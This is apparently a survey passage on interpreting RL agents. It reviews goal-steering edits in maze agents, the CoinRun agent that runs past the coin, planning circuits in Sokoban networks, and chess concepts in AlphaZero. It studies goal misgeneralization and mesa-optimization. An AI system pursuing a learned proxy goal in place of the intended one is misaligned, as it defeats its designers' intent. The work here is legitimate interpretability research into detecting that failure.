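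If the level of activation indicates the agent's target, shifting that level should change the target. The researcher tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm. Normally the agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. When the researcher added 4.8 to every activation in conv4a, the agent went for the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key first in 52%. The gem was the hardest object to steer the agent toward from conv4a, where the best offset worked in 3% of trials, but an offset in conv1a worked in 50%. The agent could still navigate, although at extreme offsets it more often collected nothing.

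The thesis attributes the effects of the offsets to what it calls spatial gating. In some channels, activations are strongly negative over the areas the agent still has to visit and rise toward zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding a positive number to the whole layer would therefore make its activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone. This does not explain why a negative offset leads to the red key, and the author is unsure why it does.

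A further edit gives the best evidence that Heist agents encode positions. When the researcher set the activations for three arms of the cross to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. The agent still avoided the zeroed regions after the researcher shuffled the objects among the arms. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce this effect. The agent uses these channels, which seem to mark where there is still something to collect but not which object is there.

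The author mentions several limits. The results come from one game and one small architecture, and mostly from a single training checkpoint. The offsets push activations outside their normal range, so they may work through a pathway the agent doesn't normally use. Most of the successful edits to single channels also needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Zero is within the normal range, so the zeroing experiment is less open to this objection.

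To check whether the Heist agent's shared channels were just mixing several features together, the researcher also trained sparse autoencoders on two of the layers. The autoencoders' features likewise responded to several objects at different strengths. The thesis contrasts the shared channels with the Maze agent's dedicated cheese channels and suggests that networks with several goals may encode them differently from networks with one. But the two agents also differ in architecture and training. The Heist network has a third as many convolutional layers, and it trained on an unlimited supply of levels for four times as many steps.

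The contrast also depends on what the cheese channels encode. In a maze whose only object is the cheese, a channel that marks cheese can't be distinguished from one that marks any place worth visiting, and a channel of the second kind would resemble what the thesis found in Heist. The red gem experiment only partly separates these possibilities, because the agent had never earned a reward for reaching the gem. A better comparison would train two agents of the same design, one with a single rewarded object and one with several, and apply the same edits to both.

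## Does the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin detect it?

The published evidence suggests that the coin has some effect on the CoinRun agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent encodes the coin's position when the coin isn't in its usual place. Most of this evidence comes from a 2020 study of what affects one network's value estimate, and from an attempt to repeat the analysis with the coin moved.

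### A coin feature in the value estimate

Hilton and colleagues trained a network with five convolutional layers on ordinary CoinRun levels for about 2 billion time steps. To find out which activations in a layer raised or lowered the value estimate, they used a method called integrated gradients. Let $h$ be the layer's activations and $F$ the rest of the network, which computes the value estimate from them. The attribution is

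$$a=h\odot\int_0^1\nabla F(\alpha h)\,d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The method scales all the activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one contributes to the change in the value estimate. The entries of $a$ sum to $F(h)-F(0)$, so a positive entry means that the activation raised the estimate.

They then applied non-negative matrix factorization to the attributions from a few thousand frames, handling positive and negative parts separately. Factoring attributions rather than activations favors features that affect the value estimate, so the factorization is less likely to miss a small object like a coin among the platforms. In the third convolutional layer, this produced separate features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, each corresponding closely to a single channel. Attribution was usually positive for coins and negative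 for enemies.

One of the network's errors supports this reading of the coin feature. The value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one time step when a curved yellow-brown background shape appeared beside a wall, and the network seems to have mistaken it for a coin. But coins in training were also beside a wall, so the error doesn't show how the network would respond to a coin in the open. Each activation in that layer depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, over a third of the image's width, so a channel that looks like a coin detector could also be responding to the wall.

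Positive attribution in ordinary levels doesn't settle the question either. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a value estimate that should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both methods produce the right estimate when the coin and wall appear together, but different estimates when the coin appears alone.

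To test some of the hazard features, Hilton and colleagues removed the features' directions from the input to the next layer and ran each edited network on 10,000 levels. The edit for buzzsaws raised the share of levels the network failed by hitting one from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on other failures. Making buzzsaws invisible to the original network raised that share to 32.20%. The edit produced only about 39% of that increase, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. With a similar edit for enemies moving left, failures caused by those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69% of levels.

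These edits show that features found through the value estimate can also affect the policy. Hilton and colleagues did not report a similar edit for the coin. Such an edit might have revealed little in ordinary levels, because an agent that keeps moving right will reach the coin anyway.

### Readable features and varied training

Hilton and colleagues found such clear features only in networks trained on many different levels. They tested seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then judged how consistently each network's features picked out the same objects and whether the features' attributions made sense. The table shows averages across the networks and the two researchers.

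| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed over 99% of their training levels, but they differed in how well they performed on new ones. A network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many time steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

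This led to the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training varied enough at that level. The reasoning is that training does little to favor a general feature if memorizing a few cases works as well. The evidence is limited because the ratings were subjective, the raters could partly guess the number of training levels, and they stopped once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven".

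If it is right, the coin is a special case, because CoinRun varies the layout of platforms and hazards but always puts the coin at the end of ordinary levels. During training, the network therefore benefits much less from learning to recognize a coin away from the wall than from learning to recognize a buzzsaw anywhere.

### Moving the coin

A 2021 post by the team that ran the missed-coin experiment describes the team's own interpretability tests. The team took the network that Hilton and colleagues had published and ran it on levels with the coin in random places. The network ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. So a network can have a readable coin feature in ordinary levels and still run past the coin when it is placed elsewhere.

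When the team repeated the attribution analysis on these levels, the coin generally no longer had positive attribution. Several of the new features responded to coins, but some also responded to buzzsaws or colored ground, and none seemed to detect coins in every context. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive. In one episode they plotted, the value estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall.

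Langosco and colleagues later measured this on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The average value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This is stronger evidence than a single episode, but it covers only the value estimate, and the network could encode the coin's position without changing that estimate.

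The value estimate is also an unreliable guide to the policy's goal. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the value estimate was highest just before it. They conclude that the policy had learned to move right, while the value estimate had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. The policy could therefore respond to the coin in ways the value estimate does not show.

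There is some behavioral evidence that the agent detects the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often, which suggests that seeing the coin has some influence on their actions. Armstrong and colleagues instead compared the trained agent with the crude rightward policy described earlier, and they suggest that its small advantage might come just from avoiding hazards and not getting stuck. An invisible coin gives a better comparison if the same agent plays with the coin visible and invisible, because its skill at avoiding hazards is then the same.

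Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much less likely to run past it, and more random placement reduced this further. One reader of their chart estimated that the drop at 2% was about threefold. Shah and colleagues instead spread coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the training levels, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere in a level.

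These results show that such networks can learn to detect a coin away from the wall, so their design does not explain why the standard agent misses it. The diversity hypothesis predicts that agents trained with some random coins would also have a coin feature that depends less on context. Comparing their features directly with the standard agent's would test this.

### Weaker detection or weaker use

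In a reply to the 2021 post, Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he saw problems with the attribution results.

First, the two analyses used different versions of the game. The published network was trained on the original CoinRun, which shows a velocity marker in the top-left corner, while the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which has no marker. The images therefore differed from the training images in more than the coin's position. This may especially affect the coin feature, which also responded strongly to the velocity marker when the agent was running right at full speed. The behavioral result doesn't depend on this difference, because agents trained on the Procgen version also ran past the coin.

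The team also used the levels with moved coins both to choose the feature directions and to compute the attributions. This is a problem because the original coin direction might still have had some positive attribution, but too little for the factorization to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on the levels with moved coins. He also warned that the example images for a feature show only its strongest responses. If a feature gives coins a small weight, coins may appear in most of its examples even though it mainly detects something else.

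Even if the coin direction's attribution did fall, that could have happened in two ways. For a single channel at the coin's position, the formula above reduces to

$$a_{\text{coin}}=z\,s$$

where $z$ is the activation and $s$ is the average sensitivity of the value estimate to it. If $z$ falls, the early layers are detecting the coin less strongly. If $s$ falls, the later layers are making less use of the same signal. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.

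An experiment could distinguish weaker detection of the coin from weaker use of what is detected. A researcher would take the coin direction from the network's activations on ordinary levels, keep it fixed, and render the same mid-level scene with and without a coin, using the version of the game on which the network trained. If the coin activates this direction as strongly in the middle of a level as beside the end wall, detection along this direction is intact, and any loss of attribution must come from weaker use.

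If the activation is weaker, the next step is to raise it to its usual strength at the coin's position and check whether the value estimate and action probabilities change. If they change as they do near the end wall, weak detection was the problem. If they don't, the later layers make little use of a coin signal at that position. Testing several positions would help, because the agent is always in the center of the image and coins never appear in the left half in ordinary levels, so the later layers couldn't have learned what a coin there means.

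Showing that the agent fails to detect the coin requires a probe that can use the whole layer. A weak response along one direction is not enough, because another channel might encode the coin, as the buzzsaw edit suggests.

### The missing probe

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a probe for the coin's position in a CoinRun agent that misgeneralizes. Such a probe would be the most direct test of whether the agent detected the coin it passed in this case, the most famous one of goal misgeneralization.

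The nearest substitute comes from Trinh and colleagues, who studied whether an agent could avoid running past the coin by asking for help. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and an expert on levels with moved coins. They also trained two helper policies on the levels with moved coins to choose at each step whether to follow the agent or the expert. One helper received the raw image and the other the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer.

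| Helper's input | Asked for help with coin present | Asked for help with coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that received the image consistently asked for help when a coin appeared in the middle of a level. The other helper tended to ask near ledges, and its requests did not seem to depend on where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

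That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The helper learned from reward when to ask for help and was never trained to report the coin. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking near ledges worked well whether or not the activations contained the coin's position. The experiment also covers only one late layer, and an earlier one might still encode the coin.

Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, which measures how far an observation is from those seen in training. When they applied it to the agent's activations, they found no correlation between a coin in the middle of the level and a request for help. This is little evidence about whether the agent detects the coin, because the detector barely outperformed methods based on the agent's uncertainty even when applied to raw images, which contain the coin. They suggest that the coin may take up too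 few pixels to stand out.

A dissertation reports that networks trained to predict CoinRun's reward had low error on ordinary test data but badly mispredicted the reward out of distribution. The networks did not adequately represent the relevant features. This makes it more plausible that the agent fails to encode moved coins, but the networks did not choose actions, so the result doesn't establish what a trained agent encodes.

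Other work on such agents relies on behavior. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) judges whether a CoinRun agent intended to get the coin by asking whether it would act differently if it were guaranteed to get the coin. The standard agent would not, so the paper concludes that it did not intend to get the coin, whereas an agent trained with coins in varied places did. This test would give the same result whether the standard agent failed to detect the coin or detected it and ran past. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare training methods by the rewards agents earn, which does not distinguish these two cases either.

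The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with the controls described earlier. A researcher would place coins at random and probe every layer of the standard agent for the coin's position in the image, especially in frames where the coin is visible and the agent goes on to miss it. It would be useful to compare the results with those from an agent trained with randomly placed coins. A probe for buzzsaws would check that the method can find a small object the agent is known to use.

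## What do Sokoban agents encode about boxes, targets and future moves?

Sokoban agents encode, for each square of the board, which way they will next push a box off it, often dozens of moves in advance. For Sokoban, researchers have run the probes and interventions that are missing for CoinRun, and have worked out much of how one network computes its moves.

### The game and the network

These studies use levels with an 8-by-8 playing area, four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box by walking into it. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a little for every step. Since the agent can't pull boxes, an early mistake may make a level unsolvable long before it affects the score.

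Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the network that the later studies examine, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its core is a stack of convolutional recurrent layers, whose memory consists of channels laid out like the board. The standard version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. With $i_t$ for the encoded image and $s_t$ for the recurrent state, the update is

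$$s_t=f(f(f(s_{t-1},i_t),i_t),i_t)$$

The top layer also feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, and a final fully connected part computes the action probabilities and the value estimate.

The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in search procedure or model of the game's rules. It still solved 99% of ordinary test levels after a billion training steps, compared with 84% for an agent that plans with an explicit model of the environment.

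Trained DRC agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when they were made to stand still for up to ten steps at the start. The board did not change during those steps, so the agents received no new information. A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve. This was the first clue to what the DRC was doing. It evidently did something useful with the extra computation, but researchers couldn't tell from its behavior what it was computing.

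### Present facts and future facts

The network's input already shows where the boxes and targets are, so a probe that finds them in the activations shows only that the network has kept this information.

Decoding future pushes is stronger evidence of computation than decoding the current board, because the input doesn't contain future pushes. If a linear probe with 160 weights fails to predict them from the board but succeeds on the activations, the network must have done most of the computation needed to predict them.

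*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, defines two such facts for every square:

- **Agent approach direction** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

These labels change after every move.

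A small level shows what the probes have to predict. The board is 4 by 4, with the agent at row 2, column 1, a box to its right at row 2, column 2, and the target at row 4, column 3. There is a wall at row 4, column 2. The shortest solution takes five moves: right (which pushes the box right), up, right, down and down (which push the box onto the target). If the agent plays this solution, a perfect pair of probes would give these answers before the first move:

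| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | never | agent from below | agent from the left | never |
| Row 2 | never | box right, agent from the left | box down, agent from above | never |
| Row 3 | never | never | box down, agent from above | never |
| Row 4 | never | (wall) | never | never |

If a cell lists only the agent, its box label is "never". The target's box label is also "never" because the box stays there once it arrives. After the first move, both labels at row 2, column 2 change to "never", but the rest of the plan stays the same.

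The squares at columns 3 and 4 of row 2 are both empty floor, so a probe that receives only the raw contents of one square must give the same answer for both, even though a box will later be pushed off one of them and never touch the other. A probe that receives a 3-by-3 patch of the board can do a little better. At row 3, column 3, the patch would include the target directly below, so the probe could predict "down".

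### How much the probes recover

Bush and colleagues trained an agent for 250 million steps, fitted their probes on 106,600 time steps and tested them on 25,700 others. The macro F1 scores below are averages of the F1 scores they report for the five labels.

| Decoded fact | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
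| Agent approach direction | 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1x1 probes do well on the activations, so the network stores most of the information about a square at the matching position. Widening the patch helps the raw-board probes much more than the activation probes, including at the 5x5 and 7x7 sizes that Bush and colleagues tried.

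The gap between the activations and the raw board overstates what the network has computed, because a single position in the recurrent state can reflect the whole board, while the raw-board probe receives only a patch. A larger, nonlinear probe on the full board would be a stricter baseline, although a powerful enough one could itself learn to play Sokoban. The 3x3 score of 0.52 shows that some future pushes can be predicted fairly easily from nearby objects.

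Bush and colleagues also tested two simpler labels, which record only whether the agent will later step onto a square and whether it will later push a box off it. Probes scored only slightly higher on these than on the labels that include direction, so the network encodes the direction of most moves as well as the squares involved.

### How the decoded plan forms

The decoded arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues treat the whole set of arrows as the agent's internal plan and track how it develops from tick to tick.

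In many levels, the paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, and several paths grew in the same tick. Sometimes the first decoded plan contained a mistake that later disappeared. In one level, the plan sent a box down a corridor that the box would have blocked, then rerouted it a few ticks later along a longer path. In others, the plan sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. The researchers designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how common this behavior is.

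Broader evidence suggests that the plans improve with computation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 episodes, the probes' macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks this added. They also built levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target but closes off a corridor with another box and target at its far end. The agent needed more extra steps to avoid this mistake when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no extra steps for the shortest corridors and three for the longest. We would expect this if a path has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

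When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through an episode, the decoded plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan used the shortcut in some levels but not in others. They suggest that the network may not revise a planned route once it is complete.

### Steering the agent along a chosen route

To test whether the agent uses these codes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to those at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level.

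| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe directions worked much better than random ones, although the success of random directions varied widely, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points for the agent's path. Some random edits evidently worked well, perhaps because any disturbance on the short path can divert the agent from it.

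Another experiment used 200 levels with a corridor that a careless first push would block. The agent solved none of them without extra time, but adding the direction for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. This result is harder to explain as disturbance, because a damaging edit would be unlikely to improve play.

The researchers also saved the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and fitted new probes to each version. Versions with higher probe scores gained more from five extra steps of computation before the first move. This fits the idea that the agent uses the extra time to improve the decoded plan, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation is weak evidence by itself.

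### Fifty steps ahead

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on a DRC(3,3) they had trained for 2 billion steps. They used hard levels, which an agent can't solve by just pushing each box to the nearest target. Their box-direction probe had an F1 of 86.4% and was right about at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They split the data by time step, which may make both figures slightly too high.

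Their interventions had smaller effects than those of Bush and colleagues. Editing the activations to change the decoded box direction changed the agent's action accordingly in 49.3% of cases, compared with 7.1% for edits to the agent's own direction. Many of the failed edits would have made the agent push a box into a position it could never leave. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping a box, the rates rose to 82.5% for box directions and 20.7% for agent directions.

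Bush and colleagues edited several squares, repeating the edits at every step, in levels with one clear choice. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square of the box or agent, in ordinary hard levels. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, the rest of the plan still conflicted with the edit, which may explain why many edits failed.

Taufeeque and colleagues also investigated why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The probes suggest that its plan isn't ready. At the start of these cycles, the F1 of the decoded plan was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. During the cycles, F1 rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside them.

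If the agent circles to gain time to compute, it should circle less when given extra time. Forcing it to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers then trained new agents with a "wait" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more these agents waited, while the total number of steps they spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant. Some cycles are probably accidental, but training seems to have reinforced most of them because they allow more computation before an irreversible push.

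### How the network builds a path

In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues examine the same network without relying on probes. They looked at each of the 96 channels in its recurrent state and found 20 that track future box pushes in a single direction, 10 that track the agent's future moves, and 29 that combine directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the rest, 8 mainly mark targets, 8 hold the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

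Explaining the box channels' activations requires information about future moves as well as the current board. Predictions based on both had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true activations, compared with less than 0.20 for predictions based on the current board alone.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network store two pushes for the same square. If the agent will push one box right across a square and later push another down across it, a long-term channel stores the downward push until the first box has passed. Bush and colleagues' label records only the next push, so their probe would miss the second one.

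To see how the paths grow, consider the channel for pushing a box down. A simplified version of its update at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$d_{i,j}\leftarrow d_{i,j}+\alpha\,d_{i-1,j}+\beta\,d_{i+1,j}+s_{i,j}$$

The real network also has gates and nonlinear functions. The $\alpha$ term extends a path forward, because a box pushed down from the square above arrives at this square and may be pushed down again. The $\beta$ term extends a path backward, because if the plan includes a downward push from the square below, a box must first reach that square, perhaps from this one. The last term, $s_{i,j}$, comes from the objects on the board. It is positive near boxes and targets, where paths start, and negative where paths have to stop, such as at a wall.

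In our small level, the channel for "down" might become active at the box, in row 2, column 2, and spread to the square below it. The next square is a wall, so the value there is negative, and the $\beta$ term carries that negative value back up the column and weakens the path. The channel for "right" also starts at the box and spreads to row 2, column 3, where it meets a path that grows upward from the target through rows 3 and 2 of column 3. Where a path turns, a separate set of weights passes activation from one direction's channel to another's.

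The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so the strongest suppresses the rest. At the box's own square, "right" and "down" are now both active, but the wall has weakened "down", so "right" suppresses it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several parts of this account:

- They erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step and recomputed their values from the current observation alone. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.
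- They looked for cases in which a path faded just after a neighboring square had turned negative, and forced the negative value to be positive. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones, where competition between directions can also weaken a path.
- In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" inhibit each other. Both routes then stayed active.
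- They edited the box channels to make the agent take a different action, which worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. For the agent's own moves, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the difference to the probes, which also put weight on channels that correlate with the plan without driving it.

They found similar channels and path-extending weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

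The account also explains a failure on large boards. The network trained only on 10-by-10 levels, counting the outer walls. To run it on bigger ones, the researchers replaced its fixed-size output stage with probes for the next action. It solved one level with a long detour at 20 by 20 but failed larger versions. Its behavior alone couldn't show whether it had failed to detect the distant target. In the channels, the path faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the recurrent state by 1.2 enabled the network to solve the level at up to 40 by 40. The failure was therefore due to the limited length of path the network could sustain, not to the agent losing track of the target or pursuing something else.

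### Is this planning?

Under some definitions, planning requires an agent to simulate the future with an explicit model of its environment, which the DRC does not have. Guez and colleagues instead proposed judging planning by behavior, expecting an agent that plans to generalize to new situations, learn from relatively little data and benefit from extra thinking time. The DRC does all three, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might too. Bush and colleagues therefore ask whether the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They also point out that a trained network can serve as a model even if nobody built one in. The path-extending weights support this, since they encode where a box ends up after each push.

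The probes might only be predicting habits. The future moves of an agent with fixed habits are also predictable, and any network that computes its next move may contain hints about later ones. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to decode future box moves with an F1 of 84.5% from a feedforward network that had no memory and could not refine a plan from one step to the next. So future moves can be decoded even from a network that lacks the step-by-step process seen in the DRC.

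The DRC evidence goes further because the decoded paths improve with extra computation and editing them changes the route. Bush and colleagues also removed the agent from some levels. With no agent to push the boxes, there was no future behavior to predict, but the decoded paths still connected boxes to targets. In some of these levels the paths later disappeared, and the researchers could not explain why.

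Whether the network evaluates alternatives is more contentious. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search. They had found no representation of each plan's value, and the extra time the network needed on a level hardly correlated with how much work the level took a standard search algorithm.

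Their later paper largely resolves the doubt about competing plans, since it shows two routes active at once and a mechanism that selects between them. The researchers argue that the path activations work somewhat like values, because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal optimization. However, the activations are not estimates of future reward, and the conclusion depends on counting this competition between paths as optimization.

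The network normally takes short routes because it finishes building them sooner, without comparing their lengths. In one experiment, the researchers started it with two partly built paths in its recurrent state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, although each step reduces the reward and an agent that compared values should prefer the shorter one. When the longer path had three squares left to fill and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

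The account also doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. Nearly all the evidence comes from Sokoban, where a network whose memory is laid out like the board can represent a path at the matching positions in its activations. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning by a DRC in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but that game is also played on a grid.

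## What do self-taught chess networks encode about the board?

Self-taught chess networks encode many of the facts that human players look for, such as whether one side can capture the other's queen. At least one chess network also encodes the move it is likely to make after the opponent's reply. The input already lists the position of every piece, so researchers are more interested in concepts that must be computed from those positions, which include material (the combined value of a side's pieces), mobility (how freely those pieces can move), king safety and threats.

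Most of the evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learns chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network computes a probability for each move and an estimate of the position's value, and Monte Carlo tree search uses both to decide which lines of play to explore. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match those produced by the search and its value estimates match the results of the games.

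### Probing for a chess concept

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained the network for a million steps and probed every layer at many checkpoints. They studied the network without its search. Each of its 20 layers has 256 channels on an 8-by-8 grid, for a total of 16,384 activations per layer.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. Some of its concepts come from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluates positions by combining separate scores for material, mobility, king safety and other features. Each score is usually White's value minus Black's. The paper adds 116 concepts of its own, many of them about specific patterns of pieces.

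The positions came from 100,000 randomly chosen human games. Each probe had up to 100,000 training positions and 30,000 test positions. Every checkpoint processed the same positions, so a change in a probe's score between checkpoints can't come from a change in how the network plays. Positions from one game could end up in both the training and test sets, but this probably matters little, since the sample took only one or two positions from a typical game.

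With $h_i$ for a layer's activations on position $i$ and $c_i$ for the concept's value, each probe minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_i\big(w\cdot h_i+b-c_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The penalty on the right pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues balanced the data and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. All other scores are $R^2$ values.

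### When and where concepts become decodable

For most concepts, probes score poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network. Scores often stay low until about 32,000 training steps and then rise quickly. In the trained network, they typically increase with depth until about layer 10 and then level off. The table gives examples, with details from the longer first version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

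| Concept | How the probe's score changes |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | Very low early in training; above 0.75 after 10 layers from 64,000 steps on; level from 128,000 steps |
| The side to move is in check | Rises over the first layers |
| The side to move can capture the opponent's queen | Rises over the first layers to a high level |
| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Keeps rising throughout the network |
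| Stockfish's threats score | Peaks in an early layer, then falls sharply in well-trained networks |
| Stockfish's material imbalance score | After 100,000 steps, becomes harder to decode from late layers |
| Pawns on squares of the same color as a bishop | Low even at its best |

The gradual rise for checks and captures fits the network's design, because a bishop's influence along a diagonal takes several convolutions to spread across the board. McGrath and colleagues saw this directly using non-negative matrix factorization. One group of channels in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and a group in the third layer marked diagonal moves of any length. Another group in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most groups in later layers remain unexplained.

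A checkmate threat depends on what the opponent could do next, so McGrath and colleagues take the network's encoding of it as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead. The probe for Stockfish's total score gave a further hint. Among the positions with the largest errors, the probe's prediction favored White more than Stockfish did in 12. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out the rest of an exchange because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has more need to anticipate the next capture.

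### What the probe scores leave open

The study includes three baselines: the raw board, the untrained network and random target values. Scores for the random values were zero everywhere. A second training run produced similar patterns.

The raw-board baseline is weak, however, because the probe is sparse. The difference in piece counts between the two sides is a weighted sum of the input, so an unrestricted linear probe could compute it perfectly from the raw board, but the sparse probe could decode it only from the trained network. For this concept, the higher score after training shows that the network encodes the difference more compactly, not that it computes something a linear probe couldn't. The increase in score for checkmate threats is better evidence of computation, because no simple weighted sum of piece positions can determine whether there is a mate.

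The sparsity penalty also makes low scores hard to interpret. Low-scoring concepts disproportionately involved pawns, and a few scored near zero in every layer. McGrath and colleagues point out that there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe with few nonzero weights may be unable to cover them all. Similarly, if a channel marked capturable queens wherever they stood, a sparse probe might put weight only on the squares where queens are most often at risk and miss the rest.

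Some low scores may occur because the network evaluates positions differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's threats score combines which threats exist with how much each is worth, so the probe will do poorly if a network detects every threat but weights them differently. This may be why the threats score was hard to decode when specific threats, such as the capture of a queen, were easy.

The problem with high scores is that chess concepts are correlated, so their labels are often confounded. McGrath and colleagues note that it can be impossible to separate two concepts by editing the board. Suppose a rook attacks a queen that is shielding its own king. Moving the queen out of the rook's path saves it from capture by the rook but puts the king in check. Editing the activations would avoid this but might push the network far outside its normal range. The study reports correlations and doesn't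 test whether the network uses what the probes decode.

### Concepts and the value estimate

McGrath and colleagues did test how well the concepts predict the network's value estimate. They fitted

$$\hat v=\tanh(w\cdot c+b)$$

where $c$ is a list of concept values for a position and $\hat v$ is the predicted value estimate. The function $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of the real estimate.

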